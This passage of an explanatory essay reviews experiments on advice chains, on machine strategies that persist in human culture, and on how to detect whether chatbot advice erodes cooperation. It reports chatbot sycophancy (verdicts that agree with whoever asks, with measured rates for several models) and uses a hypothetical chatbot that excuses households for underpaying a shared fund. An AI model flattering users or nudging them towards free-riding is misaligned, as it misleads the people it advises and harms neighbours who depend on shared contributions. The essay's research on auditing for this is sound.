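It is surprising that reading the advice aloud mattered this much, because players in the public advice groups were already close to having common knowledge on a strict definition. Their instructions, which the experimenter read aloud, said that everyone was looking at the same messages. Hearing the messages may have assured players that the others had taken them in, since anyone can ignore a sheet of paper. It may also have made the experimenter seem to endorse the advice. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and only the first is about what players know of each other.

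### How many chains were there?

In each of the first four experiments, every chain began with advice from the same founding group, and each later group built on the one before. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the many players, this leaves only one independent observation per experiment, or four in total. If common-knowledge and private advice were equally good, common-knowledge advice would still do better in all four experiments by chance one time in sixteen.

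The evidence on public advice is thinner, because only two of the four experiments included it, with seven groups in total. The collapse to 9.1% in the last round may therefore be weak evidence about public advice in general. A discouraged early group could have passed its pessimism to everyone later in its chain.

The fifth experiment avoids this problem because no group in it advised another. But the reported p-value of 0.0015 overstates the evidence. With four groups in each condition, a rank test on the group averages can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.029, even if every group that heard the advice did better than every group that only read it. The researchers must have treated choices within a group as independent, although its members spent ten rounds reacting to each other.

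*Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, 2009) offers some support from a coordination game similar to the weakest-link game. Generations of players passed on advice that was private, almost common knowledge or fully common knowledge. In an early version of the study, cited by Chaudhuri and colleagues, players reached the outcome that was best for everyone when the advice was common knowledge.

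### Choosing which advice survives

In these chains, each group's advice went to the next group unedited. In *Breeding Cooperation*, Lubell, Hillis and McCabe (2010) instead chose which advice to pass on. Groups of three to nine students played 20 rounds of a public goods game and then wrote advice. The researchers showed the next generation the most cooperative set of five messages, four of which urged players to contribute everything. Hillis and Lubell published a later version of the study in 2015.

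The selected advice raised contributions more than conversation during the game did. In the first generation, groups whose members could send each other messages contributed 2.45 tokens more per round than groups whose members couldn't. Second-generation groups that had read the advice but couldn't send messages contributed 4.5 tokens more than the same comparison groups. Adding conversation to the advice raised contributions only slightly more, so the two seem to serve much the same purpose. Players who can talk need several rounds to agree to cooperate, while those who had read the advice could cooperate from the start.

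This was a pilot study, and nobody in the second-generation groups without conversation received any money. Lubell and colleagues estimate from their other groups that paid players would have contributed about 0.8 tokens less, which would still leave an increase of about 3.7. The relative size of that increase is harder to judge because the paper gives the maximum contribution as 20 tokens in one place and 10 in another. The experiment covered only two generations, so it can't show whether the effect would have lasted without further selection.

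The most cooperative advice did not come from the most cooperative group. Lubell and colleagues suggest that people who have watched cooperation fail may write warmer advice to spare others the same experience. Whoever selects the messages can therefore pass on a strategy that the advisers never managed to follow. The researchers expect that showing newcomers the most selfish advice could spread defection, but they did not test this and wonder whether it would be easier or harder than spreading cooperation.

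Companies that train chatbots also select advice in this way, usually without thinking about cooperation. People have written many kinds of advice about sharing costs with neighbours, and training affects which kind a chatbot repeats to the next person who asks.

### Is a chatbot's advice private?

A conversation with a chatbot is like private advice because nobody else hears it. Suppose the four households meet each spring, and the longest-standing resident explains the gravel fund and asks everyone to pay in full. After a few years they drop the meeting because anyone with a question can ask a chatbot. The chatbot may give every household the same explanation and request, but no household knows that the others have heard it, so the advice does less to convince them that the others will pay.

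The earlier model of the prisoner's dilemma shows how this could matter. Take a player who cooperates only if the partner is at least 50% likely to. Without advice, 40% of partners cooperate, and among those who have heard a good case for cooperating, 60% do. If somebody reads that case aloud to everyone, the player expects 60% and cooperates. If the player hears it privately and sees a one-in-four chance that the partner has heard it too, the expected rate is

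0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45%,

and the player defects. The advice is equally sound in both situations. Dal Bó and Dal Bó's golden-rule message likewise raised contributions less when players knew that their partner might well not have seen it.

Players contributed less with private advice than when the advice was common knowledge, but the private messages were also less cooperative, so the chains don't show how much of the difference came from privacy itself. The fifth experiment held the messages constant, but it compared reading them aloud with a shared sheet, not with private advice. We therefore don't know how private advice would have done if it had been as strongly worded as the advice in the best chains. Contributions also didn't rise steadily as players shared more of the advice, since groups with a shared sheet gave less on average than groups with private messages.

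Private advice also did no detectable harm compared with no advice. If the households on the road never met or discussed the fund, there would be no common knowledge for a chatbot to displace. The danger is limited to groups that stop using a shared source of advice, such as a meeting, a newsletter or a respected neighbour.

Schotter and Sopher's coordination game is a partial counterexample, because private advice helped there. This is probably because both advisers had seen the same result and usually recommended repeating it, so their successors received matching advice without knowing it. A popular chatbot could have a similar effect by giving neighbours the same recommendation. This should work best in coordination games, where following matching advice is in each player's own interest. In a public goods game, a selfish player still gains by ignoring advice to contribute, and a conditional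 cooperator needs some reason to believe that the others will follow it.

People can also know that they share an adviser, as the informed players in Aharon and colleagues' experiment did. A company could bring its users closer to common knowledge by publishing what its chatbot recommends when people ask about shared costs, but this would help only if the neighbours read the policy and knew which chatbot the others used.

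No experiment seems to have tested whether cooperation weakens when private AI advice replaces advice that people used to share. Researchers have put machine players into intergenerational chains and registered a trial of ChatGPT advice, but they have published no results comparing the two ways of receiving advice. A direct test could start with groups that hear a cooperative message read aloud before their first game. Before the second game, half of the groups would hear it again, and in the other half a chatbot would give each player the same message privately. Some of the players with a chatbot would also learn that everyone else had received the message. If contributions fell with the chatbot but recovered among players who knew this, the drop would come from not knowing what others had been told. If contributions stayed low, players would more likely be reacting to the chatbot itself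 or to the loss of the public reading.

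## Can a strategy introduced by an AI persist after the AI is gone?

Suppose a household on the private road asks a chatbot about the gravel fund, follows its advice to pay less, and later stops using the chatbot. The household may keep paying less, and may tell the next owners of the house to do the same. The advice would then affect people who had never used the chatbot.

When the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, its strategy looked alien to observers. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that human players have since improved by learning from it. But Go players can still consult such programs, so it is unclear from Go alone whether the new strategies would survive without them. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they removed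 the machines after one generation.

### A puzzle in which early losses pay

In one experiment, 1,155 paid participants solved puzzles on a network of 12 points joined by arrows. Each player made ten moves, and following an arrow changed their score by between −50 and +400. Players could see only the arrows leading out of the point they had reached, so they couldn't plan the whole route in advance.

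The obvious strategy is to take the best arrow on offer each time. That could earn up to 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total. The 400-point arrows were out of reach until a player had accepted three losses of 50. A player who took those losses at once could then collect 400 points seven times, for a total of

7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

The researchers expected people to miss this strategy because people tend to avoid losses and to prefer immediate gains.

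The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations were entirely human. In the other half, three of the eight founders were machine players, and all later generations were human. The machine players ran a program that had trained on 1,000 networks in the five minutes that human founders had to practise on six.

Each later player saw the average scores of five players, drawn at random from the previous generation, and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched a replay of the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network alone. After doing this on four networks, they solved four new ones, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. Nobody saw the same network twice, so players had to work out a general rule from the examples. Their bonus depended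 on both their own score and the scores of those who learned from them.

### What survived

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy of accepting early losses, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person learned it directly from a machine. The strategy lasted to the final generation in nine of those 15 populations.

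Of the first people who could learn from someone else, 90% chose a machine. If they had picked a founder at random, only 37.5% (three in eight) would have done so. Almost all of them could choose a machine, since the chance that five of the eight founders include none is only 1 in 56. Because they saw only the founders' scores, they must have chosen the machines for their higher scores.

The first learners in mixed populations scored about 405 points more than those in all-human populations. By the last generation, the lead had shrunk to 229 points (95% confidence interval roughly 70 to 410). Forgetting explains less than half of this decline. In the researchers' statistical model, the average score fell by 72 points in the mixed populations, from 1,887 to 1,815, but rose by 104 in the all-human ones, from 1,482 to 1,586.

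Many people also understood what they had learned. In the mixed populations, fewer than 3% of learners described the strategy before watching anyone else play, but 40% did afterwards, with a range of about 30% to 50% across generations. One person's summary began "Take a loss for the first three moves." Later generations did not see these descriptions, so each had to work the strategy out again from the moves.

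The count of nine populations uses a lenient standard. A population counted as keeping the strategy if its best player in each generation averaged more than 2,000 points, even if the other seven had all forgotten it. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations had learned through a chain of players leading back to a machine, including those in the six populations that had lost the strategy.

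### Conditions for a lasting influence

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine can permanently change human culture only under three conditions. People must be unlikely to find the machine's strategy by themselves, because otherwise the machine adds nothing. They must be able to learn the strategy and pass it on. They must also be able to see that it works better than what they already do.

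The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to design a task that met all three requirements. In the second round, only 4 of 10 participants could reproduce the strategy even after reading an explicit description of it. A simpler version was too easy, and some people found the strategy without help. In the last round, 9 of 20 participants imitated it without error. The researchers also removed the roughly 9% of networks on which the obvious strategy scored higher. The experiment therefore shows that a machine's strategy can persist after the machine is gone, but nine in 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens outside the laboratory.

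The researchers then simulated similar populations, varying how hard the best strategy was to find and to learn. A strategy that only machines were likely to find could last when simulated players copied the highest scorer among five candidates, but it almost always died out when they copied a random player.

A rough calculation shows why it matters that people choose whom to copy. Suppose half of the people who try to learn the strategy succeed, about as many as in the last pilot. If people copy at random, 37.5% of the first learners copy a machine and half of those succeed, so 19% know the strategy. The share then halves in each generation, to 9%, 5% and 2%, so usually nobody in a group of eight still knows it.

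If people copy the top scorer, nearly all the first learners copy a machine, and about four of the eight learn its strategy. Any five candidates from that generation include at least one of those four, so everyone in the next generation can copy someone who uses the strategy, and about half of them learn it too. The strategy is still vulnerable to bad luck, because if only one player in a generation learns it, an average of three of the eight people in the next generation will not have that player among their candidates.

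In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, the algorithm's effect was shorter-lived. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) reports on 177 people who solved similar puzzles in chains of eight players, each of whom saw only the previous player's solution. In half of the chains, an algorithm that did not avoid large losses replaced the second player. On puzzles where avoiding losses was a mistake, the next player scored 31 points more than in an all-human chain. The player after that scored 13 more, which could be due to chance, and later players gained nothing.

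People in the earlier experiment also copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from equally successful human solutions, even though they didn't know which were which. They were reluctant to copy moves with large losses from humans too. They could not compare several players' scores, and the researchers had designed the algorithm to be only about as good as a person. They also had 15 seconds to enter a solution and much less teaching than in the 2025 experiment, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the experiments came from the lack of choice between players.

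### Copying the top earner in a social dilemma

In both puzzles, one player's points didn't reduce anyone else's, so the strategy with the highest score was the best one for everybody to copy. That isn't true in a social dilemma. In the public goods game that Chaudhuri and colleagues used in their chains, for example, each of five players has 10 tokens, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. For simplicity, suppose each player contributes either everything or nothing.

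| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 26 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 10 |

Within any group, a free-rider earns 10 tokens more than a contributor. Suppose five newcomers replace a group of four contributors and one free-rider. They see that four people earned 16 tokens each and one earned 26, and they all copy the top earner. Each newcomer then earns 10 tokens, less than anyone in the group they learned from.

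Now suppose the newcomers see only each group's average earnings. Each additional contributor raises the average by 2 tokens, so the group where everyone contributes does best. Newcomers who copy that group earn 20 tokens each. Copying success therefore spreads free-riding when people compare individuals and cooperation when they compare groups.

A contributor can earn more or less than a free-rider in a different group. If one group has five contributors and another has none, each contributor earns 20 tokens and each free-rider earns 10. But a free-rider among four contributors earns 26 tokens, the highest possible amount.

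The three conditions for a lasting influence also apply differently to free-riding. People don't need a machine to discover it, since some students in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment free-rode no matter how much the others gave. So a chatbot that recommends free-riding would mainly make a familiar strategy more common, and people could still use it after the chatbot was gone. Free-riding is also very easy to learn, and anyone who compares individuals within a group can see that it is profitable.

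Brinkmann and colleagues cite work by McKee and colleagues (2023) suggesting that machines can find ways of fostering cooperation that people are unlikely to consider. Such a method would meet the first condition, but its benefits would go to the group, so people who only compared their own earnings with those of a free-riding neighbour might abandon it even if it worked.

### What people do with information about earnings

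Real people don't always copy the top earner, and they differ in what they want to know about others. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* (van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing, 2015), 200 people could pay a small amount to see what members of their group had chosen and how much each had earned. Most consistently looked either at what everyone had chosen or at the choices and earnings of a few others.

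A month later, the researchers had 160 of the same people play a 20-round social dilemma in groups of five, and placed most of them with others who had the same habit. Cooperation started at 36% in groups that looked at everyone's choices and 35% in groups that looked at earnings, but over the whole game the groups that looked at earnings cooperated considerably less. People who saw that the opposite choice had earned much more tended to switch to it, while cooperators who saw many other cooperators tended to keep cooperating.

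The participants had chosen their own habits, so other differences in personality could have contributed to the gap. But van den Berg and colleagues found a similar gap when they simulated groups that differed only in simplified versions of the two ways of learning.

Information about a player's own earnings may be enough to reduce cooperation. In an experiment described in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, contributions fell from 49% to 18% over nine rounds when players saw only their own payoffs, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only information about the others.

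*Do people imitate when making decisions?* describes an experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Those who could see their neighbours' earnings were more likely to switch to the choice of a neighbour who earned more. Even so, overall cooperation was about the same as when earnings were hidden.

Simulations suggest that a machine's good example may not be enough to establish cooperation when people copy top earners. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024) describes simulated populations that included programs designed always to cooperate. These programs raised cooperation when the simulated people cared little about earnings. But when people closely copied the most successful strategies and anyone could meet anyone, defection remained dominant even while the programs were present.

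### Comparing whole groups

The experiments on group comparison mostly support the other half of the example. Cárdenas and Mantilla (2015), in *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance*, told players their individual rank and their group's rank after each round. On average, low-ranked individuals contributed less afterwards, while low-ranked groups contributed more. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, found that merely comparing a group with another, independent group raised cooperation.

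The effect isn't always large enough to detect. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) told students in Valencia at the start that they would learn after ten rounds whether their group was in the top two thirds or the bottom third. These students contributed 42% of their money, compared with 35% in ordinary groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. They saw the ranking only once, after the ten rounds, so they couldn't use it to adjust their behaviour during them.

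Contributions were far higher, averaging 92%, in a version with higher stakes, where the lowest-earning third of the groups could not play the next ten rounds. When the researchers instead removed the lowest-earning third of individuals, contributions averaged 36%, about the same as with no threat. As in the worked example, rewarding successful groups favoured contributors, but rewarding successful individuals did not.

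After the threat ended, the students in the surviving groups went back to free-riding, and contributions fell from 85% to 28% over the next ten rounds. If a chatbot raises cooperation, the same could happen when people stop using it.

Learners in Brinkmann and colleagues' puzzle chose whom to copy, but none of these experiments let newcomers choose which group to learn from. A newcomer to the private road might well compare groups. Neighbours can't easily see the money a family saves by underpaying, but anyone can see that this road has potholes and the next one doesn't. A newcomer who copies success would pay in full after learning that everyone on the smooth road does, but might pay nothing after hearing a neighbour boast about having paid nothing for years.

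### Lasting effects without copying

AI advice could also have a lasting effect if newcomers learned only how much others had given. In the earlier model of repeated contributions, selfish advice to a single generation would have only a temporary effect, because contributions gradually recover once the advice stops.

The result is different if people cooperate only when enough others do. Suppose everyone in a new generation cooperates if at least half of the previous generation did, and defects otherwise. A population of cooperators can then keep cooperating indefinitely. But if AI advice lowers cooperation to 40% for a single generation, everyone in every later generation defects, even though none of them received advice. Advice that raised cooperation to at least half for one generation could restore it just as permanently.

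Most real groups probably fall between these two cases. The chains of human players in Schotter and Sopher's coordination game switched from one convention to another with no change in the rules. But a coordination game has two stable outcomes even for selfish players, while a public goods game has two only if enough players are willing to match what others give.

### A registered trial with ChatGPT

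In December 2024, Yangfei Lin of Zhejiang University registered the experiment that would come closest to answering this question. Lin (2024), *The effects of different types and sources of advice on promoting cooperation*, planned to pass advice along three generations of a public goods game with 700 participants. The first 100 would play and then write advice for their successors, including a recommended contribution. Of the other 600, 200 would receive no advice, 200 human advice and 200 advice from ChatGPT. Some would get the advice privately, and others together with their whole group.

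Lin expected advice to raise contributions, and expected human and AI advice to have different effects. Data collection was due to end in January 2025, but the registry still lists the trial as in development and gives no results. No paper from it seems to have appeared, and no other published experiment seems to have followed AI advice through several generations of a social dilemma, which would be the decisive test.

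Even if the trial went ahead as planned, it might not show whether AI's influence lasts. According to the registration, the second generation will leave advice for the third, but it is unclear whether the third generation in the ChatGPT groups will read that advice or new advice from ChatGPT. The trial can test whether ChatGPT's influence survives only if the third generation reads advice written by people ChatGPT advised. If ChatGPT advises both generations, the trial can only compare two sources of advice that are both still present.

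The human advisers would also have played the game, whereas ChatGPT would write its advice from the instructions alone. Human advice might work better simply because it describes what happened. Researchers could avoid this by also giving ChatGPT the results of the first generation's games.

Dividing 200 people between two generations and two ways of receiving advice would also leave only about 50 in each combination. If they played in groups of five, each combination would provide only ten independent observations, because players within a group influence each other.

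The result of such a trial is hard to predict. Hillis and Lubell (2015) found that cooperative advice from people raised the next generation's contributions, but in the 2010 pilot study the researchers had picked out the most cooperative messages. Mutzner and colleagues found no after-effect of playing with a supposed AI, but the same people played both games and nobody received advice. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review published in October, concludes that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation.

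A trial could separate the two ways an influence might last by showing some third-generation players only the second generation's advice and others only how much that generation had contributed. If selfish advice from ChatGPT still lowered contributions among the players who read the advice, people would be passing its recommendation on. If it lowered contributions only among those who saw past contributions, people would have stopped passing the recommendation on but would still be reacting to the behaviour it had caused.

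## How could a decline in cooperation caused by AI advice be detected?

Suppose four households on a private road each owe £200 a year for gravel. A chatbot suggests that one household keep back £40 in case it has to fill the pothole outside its own gate, and tells another that paying a little less is reasonable in a year when heating costs so much. The fund drops from £800 to £720, and the residents attribute the drop to heating bills rather than to the chatbot's advice.

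Nobody on the road would suspect the chatbot, because each reply is defensible and the average shortfall of £20 per household could be ordinary variation. No household knows what it would have paid without the advice, or what the chatbot told the others. Contributions also fall in repeated games without AI advice, as they did in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, so a decline alone does not show that AI advice caused it.

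### Auditing the advice

The cheapest method is to ask chatbots for advice on social dilemmas and score how strongly their answers favor cooperation. This requires no participants, and researchers can repeat it whenever a company changes its model.

One useful check is to describe the same dispute to a chatbot twice, once from each side. If the chatbot tells one household it may pay less, then tells the neighbour that this household is being unfair, it is agreeing with whoever asks. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) applied this check to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using 1,000 conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had sided with the original writer in every case, and a second version of each conflict told the story from the other person's viewpoint. The chatbots gave a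 short verdict on each version, and Klem and Peters counted how often they found the narrator not at fault in both.

Klem and Peters got different results depending on how they accessed the model. The public uses a website or app, where the company may add its own instructions, while researchers mostly use an interface for developers. ChatGPT cleared both people in a conflict 24 percentage points more often on the public site than through the developer interface. DeepSeek did so less often on the public site (43% of conflicts) than through the developer interface (82%). Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on developer interfaces. Since added instructions can also change how a model judges free-riders, an audit should test the version that people actually use.

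If a chatbot tells each of two neighbours that they have done nothing wrong, it might be lenient with everybody rather than biased towards the user. The neighbours hear the same thing either way.

An audit of advice in social dilemmas could take 50 dilemmas and tell each from two sides. The user could lean towards cooperating, lean against it or show no preference. With four wordings of each version and five repeats, that makes

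50 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 6,000 answers per model version.

Researchers would score the recommended contribution, any claims about what others will do, any excuses for giving less, and how confident each claim sounds. They could also vary how sure the user sounds. Testing a variety of dilemmas matters more than repeating the same one, because researchers would learn little about shared kitchens or overfishing from 6,000 answers about gravel.

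The chatbots' answers also need to be compared with human advice. Cheng and colleagues assembled 3,027 real requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. A similar collection for social dilemmas would show whether chatbots give more selfish advice than human advisers do.

Conlon and Schwardmann have shown how to compare many models. For each of the 30 tasks in their experiment, they wrote two opening messages, one for each leaning, and sent all 60 to 54 models from eight companies. They found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models.

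Their audit scores were also somewhat related to behaviour. For each extra percentage point of supporting arguments in a chatbot's first reply, the final choices of people with opposite leanings were about 0.007 standard deviations further apart. But the scores alone would have suggested the wrong direction for the overall effect, because the chats were sycophantic but still moved people away from their leanings.

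Single questions can mislead too. GPT-5.5 gave the whole lottery prize to charity on its own, but in conversation it suggested giving far less. An audit therefore needs conversations with simulated users who have plans and argue back, though even these can show only what a chatbot recommends.

### Giving some people an adviser

To learn whether advice changes choices, researchers have to randomly assign people to a chatbot, a human adviser, or no adviser. Comparing the chatbot group with the group that has no adviser measures the effect of the chatbot's advice. Comparing the chatbot group with the human-adviser group shows what happens when a chatbot replaces a human adviser. If human advisers lower contributions just as much, replacing them with chatbots doesn't change contributions.

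*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial that shows why a comparison group is needed. Most of the 2,302 participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those participants said they had followed its advice, but so did 59.5% of a comparison group that had only chatted about hobbies. The difference of 16 percentage points is based on self-reports. A public goods game avoids that problem because researchers observe the contributions.

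Participants may doubt that a human adviser is human. Maier and colleagues promised participants that there was no deception, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human. The donation results were the same among those who believed it, but in another study such doubts could hide a real difference between human and AI advice.

The Bonn experiment suggests that advice can affect people who never receive it, so researchers should also randomise whole groups. They could give a chatbot to everyone in some groups, to some members of others and to nobody in the rest. The indirect effect is the difference in cooperation between non-users in the mixed groups and players in the groups without chatbots.

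Most experiments last less than an hour, which may be too short for a norm to change. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, who talked to a chatbot every other day except for a group without AI. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. They did not spend less time with other people. Adding a weekly public goods game to such a study would show whether cooperation also changes over several weeks.

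### How many people would it take?

Small declines need large studies. Suppose a share p₁ of people cooperate without advice and a share p₂ with it. The number of people needed in each condition is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a fall from 50% to 45%,

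n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

These numbers hold only if each person's choice is independent. When players see and react to each other's contributions, their choices become more alike, so each additional member of a group adds less information. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3 between members, the study needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many people.

| Cooperation falls from 50% to | People per condition, independent choices | People per condition, groups of five |
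|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1,560 | 3,435 |
| 40% | 385 | 850 |
| 30% | 90 | 200 |

A study with 100 people per condition can reliably detect a fall in cooperation only if it is at least about 20 percentage points. Many experiments on AI advice are around this size, so finding no effect doesn't rule out a decline of 5 points.

The multiplier applies to Møller and colleagues' five-round game, which had about 50 groups per condition, but not when people choose once and learn nothing about each other beforehand. The study randomised whole groups, but its main tests appear to treat every contribution as a separate observation, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

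Asking participants for a first answer before they get advice can greatly reduce how many are needed. Judging by the test result they report, Maier and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about £8 or more between the chatbot and no advice, which is over a quarter of the average donation. Detecting a £3 difference would take about 1,000 people per condition instead of roughly 140. But participants' first answers accounted for about 69% of the variation in their final donations. Adjusting for them would leave 31% of the variation, so about 310 people per condition would be enough. Maier and colleagues couldn't make this adjustment for the group without advice because they had asked only the advised participants for a first answer. Asking for a first answer also has a drawback, because people may stick to it once they have given it.

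Participants who ignore their assigned condition also increase the number of people a study needs. Suppose 30% of the people assigned no chatbot use one anyway, and 30% of those assigned a chatbot never use it. Actual use differs by only 40 percentage points between the two conditions, so a true effect of 5 points shows up as a difference of 2. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,800 people per condition, even when their choices are independent.

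### Measuring beliefs and norms

Researchers can't tell from contributions alone why people gave less. To measure descriptive beliefs, they can pay players for correctly guessing what the others will contribute. They should have some players guess before choosing their own contribution and some guess after, since the guess and the choice can influence each other.

It is harder to pay people for reporting normative beliefs accurately, because these beliefs have no obvious correct answer. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, addressed this by asking participants to rate how socially appropriate each possible action is and paying them if their rating matched the most common one. This rewards participants for reporting what they think others consider appropriate, rather than stating their own opinion or trying to look virtuous. The ratings, combined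 with a concern for money, predicted how behaviour changed across several versions of the dictator game.

The method also suits long-term monitoring. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that people who divided the money, people who received it and bystanders gave similar ratings. Researchers could therefore track a norm by asking people who aren't facing the dilemma.

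Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used this method for decisions that an AI makes on a person's behalf. They asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate the 11 ways one player could divide £10 with another in whole pounds. Some participants read that the player decided personally, and others that the player had handed the decision to a language model. Participants could earn an extra £0.50 by matching the most common rating for a randomly chosen split.

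Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate. But in 8 of the 11 cases, participants rated a given split less appropriate when the AI had chosen it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rating fell by 0.20 for the equal split and by 0.10 for keeping everything. A survey that asked only for the most appropriate split would have found no change.

If people weigh money against appropriateness, their choices depend more on the gap between two options' appropriateness ratings than on either rating alone. In this experiment, handing the decision to an AI lowered the ratings of both sharing equally and keeping everything, but the rating for sharing fell more, so the gap narrowed by about 0.10. That change is small and may be due to chance. A study of AI advice could ask for the same ratings of contributions of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, and check whether the gap between giving and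 keeping narrows among people who have used a chatbot. Niszczota and Antoniou calculated that they needed 550 people per condition to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations across 11 splits.

The third tool is the contribution table that Fischbacher and Gächter used to identify conditional cooperators. Suppose a player's table follows the rule 2 + 0.7 × (others' average). The player expects the others to give 10 tokens on average, and so gives 9. After advice, the rule becomes 1 + 0.7 × (others' average), and the player expects an average of 7 and gives 5.9. Of the 3.1-token drop, 1 token comes from the change in the table and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 tokens come from the lower expectation.

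Players may also fill in lower numbers because the advice has corrected a misunderstanding of the payoffs. A round with computer partners, as in the earlier experiments on confusion, helps to identify this. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Effect of the advice | Expected contributions | Contribution table | Gap between ratings | Giving to computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others seem less cooperative | fall | same | same | same |
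| Selfishness seems more acceptable | same | falls | narrows | same |
| Player understands the payoffs better | same | falls | same | falls |

Real advice may have several of these effects at once. The measures can also leave most of a drop in cooperation unexplained. In the Bonn public goods game, neither the tables nor the stated expectations accounted for much of the drop.

### Taking the AI away

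If people contribute less only while they have a chatbot, the chatbot is influencing them but hasn't necessarily weakened a norm. Researchers can test whether the norm has weakened by removing the AI and continuing the game, or by passing the players' advice to newcomers who have no AI.

If contributions recover after the chatbot is removed, the interruption itself could be the cause, since a pause or a restart can revive contributions. A comparison with groups that lose a human adviser at the same moment would show how much of the recovery has to do with AI.

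Chains of advice need many separate chains, because everyone in a chain depends on the people before them. Suppose the final generation's average contribution varies between chains with a standard deviation of 4 tokens. Detecting a difference of 2 tokens then takes

2 × 7.85 × (4 / 2)² ≈ 63 chains per condition.

With three generations of five players, that comes to 945 people per condition. In the registered trial of ChatGPT advice, Lin planned 200. Lin started from a formula that gives 96 people, enough to estimate one percentage to within 10 points. But the trial compares conditions, and 96 people in each would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

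A laboratory generation lasts about an hour, so these experiments can show whether a change in behaviour can persist after the AI is gone, but not how many years it would last on a real road.

### Evidence from everyday use

Companies that run chatbots can see what people ask and what the chatbot replies. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) automatically analysed 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The analysis classed Claude's behaviour as sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, which is a further reason for audits to include users who argue.

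Companies can also use real conversations to compare versions of a model. Anthropic replayed parts of conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and let newer models continue them. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. A company could do the same with conversations about shared costs to detect a change in its model's advice soon after an update.

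Transcripts don't show what people would have done without the AI's advice. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing users afterwards, but they may not know the answers either.

Outsiders have also begun to study such data. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each analyse about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams saw only the resulting categories and percentages. The results depended on how the teams worded the questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could check the original conversations. The pilot also left out Anthropic's business customers and developers, so it would miss advice people get through many workplace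 tools.

Classifier errors matter most when the topic is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations, or 250 of the 250,000, concerns a social dilemma. If the classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it adds about 2,500 false cases. Only about 9% of the flagged conversations would then be about social dilemmas, and a researcher who couldn't read them might never find out that most were flagged wrongly.

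Introducing AI tools gradually makes it possible to measure their effect on real behaviour. For example, a company that manages 400 apartment buildings could give residents an AI assistant in 200 randomly chosen buildings in January and in the others in July. Suppose that by June, the share of residents who pay their maintenance fees on time has fallen from 92% to 89% in the first 200 buildings and from 92% to 91% in the rest. The 1-point fall in the second group presumably has other causes, which leaves 2 points for the assistant. The buildings must be chosen randomly because managers might otherwise start with those that already had payment problems. Many residents will also be using other chatbots by then, so the comparison would measure the effect of adding one more. No published study seems to have used this design to examine AI advice and cooperation.

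Long-running surveys of trust cover whole countries, but detecting a fall from 50% to 49% in the share of people who say that most others can be trusted would take about 39,000 respondents in each of the two years. Even a survey that large couldn't distinguish the effect of AI from that of a recession or an election. Records of real contributions, such as fees paid or hours volunteered, measure cooperation more directly, but they too need a comparison between places that adopted AI tools at different times.

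### One study that combines the methods

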